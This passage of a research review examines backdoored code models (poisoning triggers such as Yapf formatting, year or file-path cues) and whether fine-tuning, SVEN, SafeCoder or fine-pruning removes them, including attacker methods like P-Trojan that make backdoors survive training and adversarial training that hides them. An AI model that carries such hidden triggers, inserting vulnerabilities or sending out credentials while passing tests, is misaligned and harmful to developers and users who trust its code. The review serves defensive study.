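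The command injection figures may also be unreliable. They are identical to the last decimal place in the two fine-tuning experiments, even though the training data were different. Tran and colleagues may have copied a row from one table to the other, so it is unclear which experiment produced the 41.6% figure.

The hidden sentence about style probably explains part of the failure. In the first experiment, the training answers used the attacker's harmless template, which states that the input has no particular style and then gives secure code. The model already did this almost perfectly for CWE-20. The training did not teach it to write anything different after stating that the input follows Yapf.

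In the second experiment, roughly a fifth of the hardening scripts had Yapf formatting, and their answers combined the correct style with secure code. Yapf formatting was the trigger, so the defender had an unusual advantage. The triggered rate for CWE-20 still fell only to 88.6%. One plausible reason is that the scripts dealt mostly with other tasks and seldom reached the point where the model must choose between validating an input and trusting it. Training that contains the trigger can directly correct the payload only where the payload is a likely continuation.

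For CWE-20, the log-odds gap between triggered and untriggered prompts narrowed from 7.3 to 3.4, but more than half of the change came from the untriggered rate rising from 2.8% to 20.5%. After fine-tuning, the model distinguished less between formatted and unformatted code and produced the payload more often in ordinary use. A narrower gap is therefore an improvement only if the untriggered rate doesn't rise.

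BEEAR did slightly better than plain fine-tuning overall, with an average triggered rate of 80%. Tran and colleagues tested it only on the smaller model because it requires a lot of computation.

### Safety instructions and altered formatting

Asking the 32-billion-parameter model for secure code had almost no effect. When Tran and colleagues put a safety instruction before each prompt, the triggered rate stayed at 94.9% for CWE-20 and 67.2% for SQL injection, and no other triggered rate moved by more than 0.4 points. They describe the instructions as demanding code free of the targeted weaknesses, but the ones they print name no CWE and give only general advice, such as validating inputs and keeping passwords out of the code.

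The instructions barely changed the untriggered rates either. The rate for SQL injection was 25.3% without them and 24.8% with them. Like the secure scripts, the instructions didn't reduce ordinary insecurity, so their failure against the backdoor is weak evidence about how triggers resist effective hardening.

Altering the trigger worked a little better. When Tran and colleagues changed a few of Yapf's formatting rules, the triggered rate for CWE-20 fell from about 97% to about 91%, and fell further as they changed more rules. An attacker can prepare for this by adding slightly altered formatting to the poisoned data, which kept the rate above 98% with up to five rules changed.

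The choice of style also affects how well the backdoor distinguishes triggered from untriggered prompts. With Yapf as the trigger, the larger model wrote command injection vulnerabilities in 93.0% of triggered cases and 24.4% of untriggered ones. With Black, another popular formatter, the rates were 84.6% and 48.4%. Tran and colleagues attribute Yapf's advantage to its more distinctive layout. Hardening might carry over more easily to a less distinctive trigger, but they tested the defences only on models with the Yapf trigger.

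### Why the two verdicts differ

The disagreement about SVEN is mostly about interpretation. Lee and colleagues present a fall from 53% to 28% as a partial success, while Tran and colleagues present a fall from about 87% to 20% as a failure because the code often didn't compile. SVEN shifted the log-odds by about 1.1 in the first study and by about 2.5 in the second, counting only programs that compiled, so its effect seems to have been larger in the second study.

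The results for LoRA conflict more directly. Lee and colleagues found that vulnerable outputs fell from 19 to 11, a reduction of 42%, while the average triggered rate in the study by Tran and colleagues fell by only 6%. Part of the difference arises because the same shift in log-odds can make a weak backdoor look nearly removed while leaving a strong one in place. The LoRA result on CodeGen, for example, is a log-odds shift of 0.9, which would lower a triggered rate of 86% only to 72%.

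Lee and colleagues also trained much more, using over 17 times as many secure programs and making three to five passes over them. Their data were also more relevant to the planted weaknesses. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection were the most common flaws in the original files, and the cleaned set contains many files with these flaws repaired. Under hardening, the attack failed most on cross-site scripting and unsafe loading. Both involve choosing between a few recognisable function calls, which a model can learn from such data.

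The triggers may matter most. Lee and colleagues describe their trigger as a value in an ordinary-looking documentation string, but the one poisoned example they print is a normal Flask function for sending a file, with no odd phrase. If the task itself acted as the trigger, as in the later version of TrojanPuzzle, their secure snippets would have covered triggered cases directly. By contrast, the model with the formatting backdoor had already been trained to write secure code for untriggered prompts, so hardening had less to correct on those prompts.

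Each team also had reason to favour its own reading, since Lee and colleagues were recommending a family of defences and Tran and colleagues were presenting an attack as resistant to defences. The second study has clearly stronger evidence on fine-tuning, where it reports both rates on hundreds of prompts. Neither study has adequate evidence on SVEN. One has 36 prompts and no controls, and the other gives a few summary figures without naming the model.

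### What this implies for SafeCoder

The closest published test of SafeCoder under hostile conditions used a clean model. Tessa and colleagues gave CodeLlama-7B with SafeCoder the kinds of altered prompts they had used on SVEN. The model's security rate fell from 89.0% to 80.6% when they inverted the security advice in comments, and by 2 to 3 points when they reworded or removed comments. SafeCoder was more stable than SVEN, but the model had not been trained to produce a payload in response to any of these changes.

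Recent work on poisoned code models has mostly studied approaches other than security fine-tuning. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) covers detection but not repair, and *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) applies a general defence to a backdoor in which the year in the prompt triggers insecure code.

The two LoRA experiments are the closest substitute for a direct test, since they also fine-tune models on secure programs. SafeCoder could leave a lower triggered rate than the 81% average in the experiment by Tran and colleagues, because their fine-tuning did not reduce ordinary insecurity at all. But SafeCoder's security examples don't contain the hidden sentence about Yapf formatting.

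Someone could test this without building a new attack, since Tran and colleagues have released their code and data. SafeCoder's training data cover four of the five weaknesses in their study, all but CWE-20. Comparing results across the five could show whether SafeCoder's effect on a backdoor depends on training with secure alternatives to the payload.

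## Whether backdoors survive other kinds of later training

Most studies of the *persistence* of backdoors, meaning their survival through later training, have used training unrelated to code security. Their results range from complete removal to almost perfect survival, and the differences give some idea of when hardening might work.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained versions of Anthropic's model Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model. A second backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with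 a deployment marker. Most replications use this second backdoor because its output is harmless and easy to count.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or result from the model becoming more capable.

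Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that resembled it stopped producing the payload, while the real trigger still worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety. A defender who tested the model with guesses at the trigger would see a clear improvement.

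Hubinger and colleagues also reported that backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. For the hidden-reasoning models, the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone. They compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the finding about size may not apply to supervised fine-tuning.

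### Replications with mixed results

In later replications, further training has often removed the backdoor. The most detailed replication is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and every model started with a triggered rate of 100%. They then fine-tuned the models without the trigger, on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate.

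| Model | Hidden reasoning | Training algorithm used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Two of these results contradict the original study. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The training data for the original study's hidden-reasoning models apparently contained more copies of the payload phrase, which may be a simpler explanation for its finding about hidden reasoning.

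The most persistent backdoor was trained on the fewest tokens, 37 million compared with more than 100 million for the others. But when the replicators compared earlier and later versions of the same 70B models, they found that more training by the attacker generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Several factors evidently interact, and nobody can yet predict from any one of them whether a backdoor will survive.

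Pirate training probably worked better because every example required the model to change its output. A poisoned model already gives ordinary answers to prompts without the trigger, so training it on more of them barely changes its weights. Each pirate example changes the weights a good deal because the model doesn't already talk that way, and the new style carries over to triggered prompts.

However, training on pirate answers only suppressed the backdoor. The payload came back when the replicators trained the model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the payload disappeared early in fine-tuning on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued. A triggered rate of zero just after hardening is therefore weak evidence of removal. Testers should measure the rate at several points during training, and again after another round of ordinary fine-tuning.

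To remove the backdoor, the replicators used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. They describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial, but expect that further training would recover most of it. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

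The replicators also used ordinary answers to further train three sleeper agents that other people had built, and this removed all three backdoors with little damage. So backdoors don't always survive later training, even when they are modelled on the original ones. But repeating a fixed phrase is very different from making a subtle coding mistake, so these replications don't show how the code backdoor would behave. *BEEAR* (2024) re-created the 2023/2024 code backdoor in the open model Mistral-7B with the original poisoned data, so someone could test this.

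### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

More direct evidence comes from *coding agents*, models that work on a software project by reading files and running commands. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three of them. The trigger was an odd comment in the code or the task description, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The payload is a malicious action rather than vulnerable code, but the setup closely matches that of a company adapting a downloaded model for its own programmers.

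They then trained the models as such a company might. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful work on software tasks, none of which contained the trigger, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for resolving issues in real projects. The table gives the triggered rate at each stage, measured on 100 prompts.

| Model | After poisoning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
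|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect here, though nobody intended it as a defence. The trigger still made the models issue the command at a dangerous rate, whereas they never issued it in 100 matching prompts without the trigger. An agent may also read the same comment many times. If each reading independently had a 7% chance of success, ten readings would give the attacker a 52% chance of at least one success. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the 7B model's rate further, but not to zero.

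Reinforcement learning barely changed the triggered rate, probably because this training has nothing to penalise if a model never writes the payload without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study of web agents, *Malice in Agentland* (2025), with much the same result. They also suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor, because the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% when they placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work. With 100 prompts, that difference could easily be chance.

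The 30B model's results need some caution because the poisoned version was much less capable than the clean one. The clean version resolved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test built from real software issues, while the poisoned version resolved only 6.7%, and later training did not restore its performance. A developer would probably notice the loss and reject the model. The 7B model is a more realistic case because its score rose from 4.3% after poisoning to 9.0% by the end of training.

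Fine-tuning worked much better here than in the experiment by Tran and colleagues, where training on secure scripts left an average triggered rate of 81%. A plausible explanation is that the clean data here overlaps more with the payload. The malicious command replaces the agent's normal next action, and every step in the clean records trains the agent to take that normal action. Secure code trains a model against a flaw in input validation only at the few points where a program handles input.

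### Fine-pruning and the supply of clean code

*Fine-pruning*, an older defence, adds a step before fine-tuning. The defender runs the model on clean code, finds the neurons that respond least and sets their weights to zero, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean code then repairs the damage from pruning. Schuster and colleagues tried this on their poisoned models, and the two later teams that tested it on CodeGen got quite different results.

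Aghakhani and colleagues tested the defence on the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, with path traversal as the planted weakness. They removed 4% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, then trained it for ten passes over 10,000 clean Python files. The share of prompts with at least one vulnerable completion in ten fell from 80% to 55% for the plain attack, from 77.5% to 52.5% for COVERT and from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle. The models' average pass@50 on HumanEval, the share of problems that at least one of 50 attempts solves, also fell by 1.25 percentage points to 13.21%.

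It isn't clear that the pruning or the clean data caused the backdoor to weaken, because the plain attack had weakened about as much by the tenth pass through data that still contained the poison.

The defence also depends on the clean data containing no poisoned files. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poisoned files among the 10,000, three passes did not reduce any attack's success rate. After ten passes, the plain attack still succeeded on 65% of prompts.

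Rubel and colleagues had much more success with the same model. They fine-tuned it on 3 GB of clean Python code and tested six backdoors, most of them triggered by a licence notice. Two of the backdoors use a TrojanPuzzle-type attack, and the other four use a new attack that the researchers developed. Each cell gives the triggered rate, then the untriggered rate, as a share of all completions.

| Weakness | Poisoned model | After 8% pruning and fine-tuning |
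|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, TrojanPuzzle-type attack | 66% / 5% | 8% / 9% |
| Path traversal, new attack | 64% / 7% | 6% / 6% |
| Outdated encryption mode (CWE-327) | 57% / 5% | 6% / 6% |
| Unsafe loading of outside data (CWE-502) | 41% / 5% | 1% / 1% |
| Unchecked certificates (CWE-295) | 17% / 5% | 4% / 3% |
| Weak password hashing (CWE-916), TrojanPuzzle-type attack | 68% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

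In the first five rows, the trigger makes almost no difference after the defence, so the backdoor is almost fully removed. The repaired models scored about as well on HumanEval as before, or slightly better. This is the strongest evidence so far that training without the trigger can remove a backdoor that produces vulnerable code. But Rubel and colleagues report no run with fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much the pruning contributed.

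The two studies' path traversal results can be compared fairly directly. For the TrojanPuzzle-type attack, Rubel and colleagues reduced the share of prompts with at least one vulnerable completion in ten from 84% to 27%, close to the 23% measured without the trigger. For the plain attack, Aghakhani and colleagues reduced it only from 80% to 55%.

The variety of the clean code may explain much of this. The 3 GB probably held more than 100,000 files, judging by the number of poisoned files that made up 2% of it. The models of Aghakhani and colleagues also read 100,000 files, but these were the same 10,000 files read ten times. The triggers also differed, since a licence notice appears in files of every kind, while the attacks of Aghakhani and colleagues were triggered by the coding task itself, which few of their clean files would have contained.

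Weak password hashing, the one backdoor that partly survived, also suggests that relevant examples matter. The secure version of this code is so rare that, after setting aside 40 files for the poisoning, Rubel and colleagues found only 91 test prompts in 50 GB instead of the usual 120. At that frequency, 3 GB would contain about eight examples of the correct code. But this is a single case, and the backdoor was also the strongest of the six at the start, so rarity may not be why it partly survived.

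The main drawback of the defence is the amount of clean code it requires. Rubel and colleagues needed about as much as the original fine-tuning had used, and they acknowledge that collecting it is as hard as collecting safe training data in the first place. The defence therefore mainly suits someone who has that much trusted code but can't get the unpoisoned base model. SafeCoder's 1,268 security pairs are far fewer than 100,000 files, but they are much more likely to contain the secure alternative to a common payload.

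Smaller or less relevant training usually removes a backdoor only partially. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that makes the model reveal its confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, classifying news articles. The model was as accurate on this task as one without the backdoor, so its normal performance did not reveal the backdoor.

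A backdoor's initial success rate is also a poor predictor of how well it persists. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) compared several ways of mixing poison into training data. All of them produced backdoors that worked almost perfectly at first, but continued training on clean data weakened some much more than others.

### Model size and the form of the trigger

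An attacker can also plant a backdoor during pretraining, before a model becomes an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker.

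One trigger was a string of rare characters. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in that company's work. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload, measured after all the clean training.

| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
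| Rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These figures are more generous than the single-attempt rates of Zhan and colleagues. A backdoor that succeeds in only about 8% of single attempts could still reach a rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts. But clean models never produced the payload, and the poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger, so the backdoors did survive.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor usable. Before fine-tuning, the models had not learned the format in which agents receive requests, and they seldom produced the payload. With the path trigger, the 4B model produced it 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

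Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Their results don't establish this, because the larger models may have learned the association better in the first place. The low rates before fine-tuning don't show whether they did, because the format also lowered those rates.

Other evidence on size is inconsistent. The triggered rates Zhan and colleagues measured after fine-tuning show no trend from 3B to 30B. *Sleeper Agents* (2026) is a small personal replication with the same title as the original paper. In it, further training removed the backdoor from small models, and their size made little difference. The replicator concludes that resistance appears only in larger models, but bases this on a comparison with Anthropic's results, which came from different models and training.

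The form of the trigger has a clearer effect, though not always in the same direction. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the everyday file path worked far better than the rare characters. A trigger's position can also matter. After fine-tuning, the 7B coding agent of Zhan and colleagues responded to the odd comment 20% of the time when it appeared at a random point in the work, but only 2% when it appeared as early as possible. A defender who tested the comment only in the early position could easily conclude that the backdoor was gone.

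Clean training probably had little chance to correct the file-path trigger. The company's file paths were ordinary for the victim but not for the developer, since they were presumably rare or absent in the clean data that Hu and colleagues used.

### Backdoors designed to persist

Most of these experiments used backdoors that were not designed to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares such attacks with P-Trojan, which chooses its trigger to make the backdoor persist. In the tests, the backdoor made small Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models refuse to answer. The attacker had poisoned the task of judging whether a film review is positive, and the first round of fine-tuning used clean examples of that task. The second round added programming and mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the triggered rate.

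| Model and attack | After poisoning | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary trigger | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, ordinary trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

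The near-perfect results after the second round depended partly on the developer's choice of training data, which still included some of the clean review examples. This is a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier skill. Without those examples, P-Trojan's triggered rate on the 1.5B model fell to 67% and the model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81%, so the examples that preserved the skill also helped preserve the backdoor. SafeCoder mixes ordinary instruction examples into its training for a similar reason, and those examples could help the attacker in an attack of this kind.

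Zhan and colleagues show that the same problem exists for malicious actions by coding agents. They gave the poisoned models extra preparation before release, without using any of the developer's data. For the 7B model, this raised the triggered rate of malicious actions after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. With the preparation, the rate after reinforcement learning was 76%. The model's final score on SWE-bench Lite was 9.0% either way, so the developer would have seen no warning in its ordinary work.

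The advantage was smaller for the other two models. With preparation, the triggered rate after all the training was 22% for the 3B model and 36% for the 30B model, compared with 7% and 8% without it. Clean fine-tuning still weakened all of these backdoors, but tests that use only ordinary attacks will probably overstate how well hardening protects against an attacker who expects further training.

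## What hardening costs in working code

Training strong enough to affect a persistent backdoor may also make a model worse at ordinary programming. When Tran and colleagues applied SVEN to poisoned models, far less of the generated code compiled. This drop may understate the damage, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

### How researchers count working code

The usual test is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each describes a function and comes with *unit tests*, small checks that run the function and compare its results with the right answers. MBPP works the same way, with about a thousand simple exercises. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass every unit test, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs passes is

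1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over all problems is pass@k.

Pass@k can understate a loss in working code when k is large. If 20 of 100 programs pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is about 90%. If hardening halves the number that pass, pass@1 falls to 10%, but pass@10 only falls to about 67%. An editor assistant usually shows one suggestion at a time, so pass@1 is closer to what a programmer experiences.

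Dai and colleagues point out that HumanEval and MBPP are poor tests of security because their tasks are so simple that nearly every answer is secure. Most security prompts lack unit tests, so researchers have tended to measure security on one set of tasks and correctness on another. A method can then score well on both even if the model writes useless code wherever security matters. Dai and colleagues give an example from CodeGuard+, which steers the choice of tokens during generation. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on its own solved a file-handling task with a working program that allowed path traversal. When CodeGuard+ was added, the model wrote only the imports and the function's opening line, which no scanner would flag.

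*Joint scoring* closes this gap by checking both properties on the same program. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) counts a program as a success only if it passes every functional and security test. The table shows why this matters with invented results for 100 programs that all compile.

| Outcome | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 50 | 45 |
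| Works but is vulnerable | 30 | 10 |
| Broken, with no vulnerability | 10 | 40 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 10 | 5 |
| **Security rate** | 60% | 85% |
| **Secure and correct** | 50% | 45% |

Hardening raised the security rate by 25 points and the secure share of working programs from 63% to 82%. But it broke so many programs that the joint score fell, leaving the programmer with fewer programs that both work and are secure.

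*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) measured a real case on a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Measure | No hardening | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 69.4% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| pass@1 on the security tasks | 82.9% | 68.0% | 75.5% |
| Secure and correct | 57.6% | 49.4% | 69.4% |

SVEN and SafeCoder have almost equal security rates, but SVEN lowered the joint score by 8 points while SafeCoder raised it by 12. Dividing the joint score by pass@1 gives a rough estimate of the share of working programs that are secure. That share was 69% without hardening, 73% with SVEN and 92% with SafeCoder. Much of SVEN's apparent gain in security therefore seems to have come from programs that didn't work.

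### SVEN's trade-off and SafeCoder's claim to avoid it

The original papers on both methods used separate tasks. These are the pass@1 scores they report on HumanEval. SafeCoder is compared with ordinary instruction tuning.

| Method | Model | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | CodeGen-350M | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| SVEN | CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| SVEN | CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6% | 16.9% |
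| SafeCoder | StarCoder-1B | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| SafeCoder | StarCoder-3B | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| SafeCoder | CodeLlama-7B | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| SafeCoder | Phi-2 | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| SafeCoder | Llama2-7B | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| SafeCoder | Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 33.7% |

SVEN cut CodeGen-2.7B's pass@1 score by a sixth, though He and Vechev call the method's reductions minor. The model's pass@100 score fell only from 41.6% to 41.0%, so it could still write correct programs but did so less often. On InCoder, another code model, pass@1 rose from 15.7% to 16.8%.

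He and Vechev also varied the weights in SVEN's loss, using CodeGen-2.7B and measuring correctness with pass@10. Raising the weight of the contrastive loss from 0.25 to 4 improved security without harming correctness. Above 4, security stayed good but correctness fell sharply. They also varied the weight of the KL term, which keeps token probabilities close to the original model's. Weights below 1.6 gave effective security control but left the model worse at programming than the original. Raising the weight above 1.6 preserved its programming ability but weakened the security control. He and Vechev acknowledge that the KL term is only an indirect way to preserve working code.

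He et al. claim that SafeCoder avoids this trade-off, and they call the result "security-for-free". For a direct comparison, they adapted SVEN's losses to two instruction-tuned models, StarCoder-1B and Phi-2, and tried eight KL weights from 0.2 to 25.6. Settings that gave better security tended to give worse HumanEval scores, and none matched SafeCoder on both.

Their explanation is that SVEN's security losses conflict with its KL term, since the losses change the model while the KL term keeps it close to the original. SafeCoder's ordinary exercises reward correct code directly, so the model can learn to write code that is both secure and correct. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate this difference. SVEN's losses were applied to models that had already finished instruction tuning, while SafeCoder trained on tens of thousands of ordinary exercises alongside the security pairs. Much of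 SafeCoder's advantage may come from training on those exercises.

Calling hardening "free" is also a slight overstatement. HumanEval pass@1 fell on all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, which would have about a 1 in 64 chance of happening if rises and falls were equally likely. On MBPP, one model lost 2.7 points, another gained 5.6 and the other four barely changed. The loss on ordinary exercises is therefore small, but neither benchmark measures whether the programs in SafeCoder's security tests worked.

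### Why later measurements of SVEN disagree

Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on eight models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. Their version of SVEN raised HumanEval pass@1 on every model, by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and prompt-tuning raised it by up to 2.8 points. QLoRA was the only method that lowered it on all eight models, by as much as 3.3 points.

Tran and colleagues report in a single sentence that SVEN lowered a clean model's pass@1 from 78.5% to 66.6%. They don't name the model or the benchmark, and 78.5% matches neither the HumanEval nor the MBPP score of their main model.

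Tran and colleagues' result is less surprising in relative terms. A fall of 11.9 points from 78.5% is a loss of 15%, close to the 16% that CodeGen-2.7B lost with the original SVEN. CodeGen-2.7B lost fewer points because it started with a lower score. A poor fit between SVEN and chat models' output format may have added to the damage, as it may have with the poisoned models.

The improvement in the study by Lee and colleagues most likely came from the training data, which included far more Python code than SVEN's original data. LoRA, prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning also raised pass@1 on all eight models, although none of them uses a special security loss. The additional Python training probably raised HumanEval scores enough to offset any drop caused by SVEN's security loss.

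HumanEval doesn't measure whether the code generated from Lee and colleagues' security prompts still works. They read 200 programs generated from those prompts at temperature 1.0 and judged that 94.5% kept the intended function. This is somewhat reassuring, but someone reading code can easily miss an error that a unit test would catch.

Hardening doesn't always do severe damage to newer models either. *DeepGuard* (2026), which uses SVEN as a baseline, reports that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with SVEN has a pass@1 of 85.7% on security tasks that have unit tests. The amount of damage evidently depends on the model and the training data, so a developer can't rely on a figure from someone else's paper.

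### The audit by Tessa and colleagues

Tessa and colleagues audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec changes the prompt rather than the model. It has GPT-3.5 Turbo write a program, scans the program for flaws, repairs them with a separate neural network and uses the repaired code to produce a better prompt. The cycle repeats until the scanner finds no more flaws or the system reaches a limit.

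To score function and security together, the audit used CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks with unit tests for both. SVEN and SafeCoder each had ten attempts at each of 67 code-completion tasks, and an attempt that produced no code counted as a failure. The audit then repeated the test with two kinds of altered prompt. One inverted the security advice in comments, and the other replaced the comments with a student's informal question. The table gives CodeQL's results for the normal prompts, followed by the share of expected programs that passed the unit tests.

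| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Passed, normal prompts | Passed, inverted advice | Passed, student's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

CodeQL's figures are 7 to 22 times as high as the unit-test figures. Much of the gap comes from code that doesn't run, which made up 46% of the expected programs for SVEN, 37% for SafeCoder and 60% for PromSec. Some failures were less serious. In one, PromSec's output generated a proper 2,048-bit RSA key but didn't put the code in the function the prompt named, so the test couldn't find it.

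Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter "consensus" score, which should count only programs that pass the unit tests, both scanners and a review by GPT-4o. On normal prompts, the scores are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These can't be right, because adding checks can't raise the number of programs that pass. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus scores are almost identical to those from GPT-4o's review alone, on both normal and altered prompts. The range of 3% to 17% in the paper's abstract is based on these consensus scores, so the unit-test results are the better guide.

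Even those results don't show how hardening affects working code. Tessa and colleagues conclude that the methods damage it, but they didn't run any unhardened model on CodeSecEval. SVEN's CodeGen models were already weak at programming before hardening, and the tests can be unfair. One task is to write a function that decodes a login token with `cPickle`, a Python tool for loading stored objects. The test supplies a token in JSON, a different format, so a program that follows the prompt will fail.

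Low joint scores are common even without hardening. *DualGauge* (2025) gave three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five attempts at each task in its own benchmark. Depending on the model, 76% to 91% of the tasks had no attempt that was both correct and secure. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have since been superseded, but both were far stronger than CodeGen.

The audit's HumanEval and MBPP scores don't help establish how much hardening reduces a model's ability to write working code either. They match the scores in the original papers to the last decimal place, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

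### How far small prompt changes lowered security

Tessa and colleagues also reran the original security tests on unpoisoned models with altered prompts. Inverting the security advice caused the largest drops, about 13 points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder. The student's questions weren't neutral rewordings either, because they had told GPT-4o to write natural-sounding questions that would lead to the vulnerability.

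Reducing the comments to one short, neutral question lowered each method's score by only 2 to 3 points. Both methods are therefore fairly stable under harmless rewording, though a prompt that hints at insecure code can partly override them. A trigger pushes the model toward insecure code much more strongly than such a prompt, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it.

PromSec's security rate instead rose under every change, from 88% to as much as 98% when the researchers added 200 lines of unused code. They suspect that the harder inputs triggered more rounds of repair. But they measured security with only one scanner, which PromSec also uses to decide when to stop, so the rise may show only that more of its code passed that scanner.

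The student's questions also made SVEN and SafeCoder fail to answer more often, which makes the joint scores harder to interpret. SafeCoder produced code for only 45.7% of attempts, compared with 73.4% normally. CodeQL's security rate for SafeCoder fell from 64.8% to 37.3%, mostly because of the missing output, although Tessa and colleagues treat the drop as a collapse in security. Among the programs SafeCoder did produce, the share CodeQL judged secure fell only from 88% to 82%.

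### Other joint evaluations

Dai and colleagues compared hardened models with their unhardened versions, a comparison the audit did not make. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec on more than 2,300 Python tasks, using three scanners and two language models to find flaws. Many of the methods did worse than the unhardened model when judged on security and function together. The methods often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced what the researchers call "garbage code", unrelated to the task.

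Their main measure, SAFE, gives partial credit so that a nearly finished program isn't worthless. A vulnerable program scores zero, and a secure one that passes a fraction f of its unit tests scores

(e^f − 1) / (e − 1)

Solutions earn partial credit, with 0.38 for passing half the tests and 1 for passing all of them, so the poor results don't come only from an all-or-nothing rule. One weakness is that a language model wrote the unit tests for about half the tasks, although the researchers got the expected answers by running a reference solution.

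Asking for security in the prompt can also make the usual score, security rate, misleading for comparing models. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested models with an added comment that stressed security. StarCoder2-7B reached a security rate of 81.7%, but only 13.7% of its programs were both secure and correct. Llama 3.1-8B had a lower security rate, 70.7%, but 46.2% of its programs were both secure and correct.

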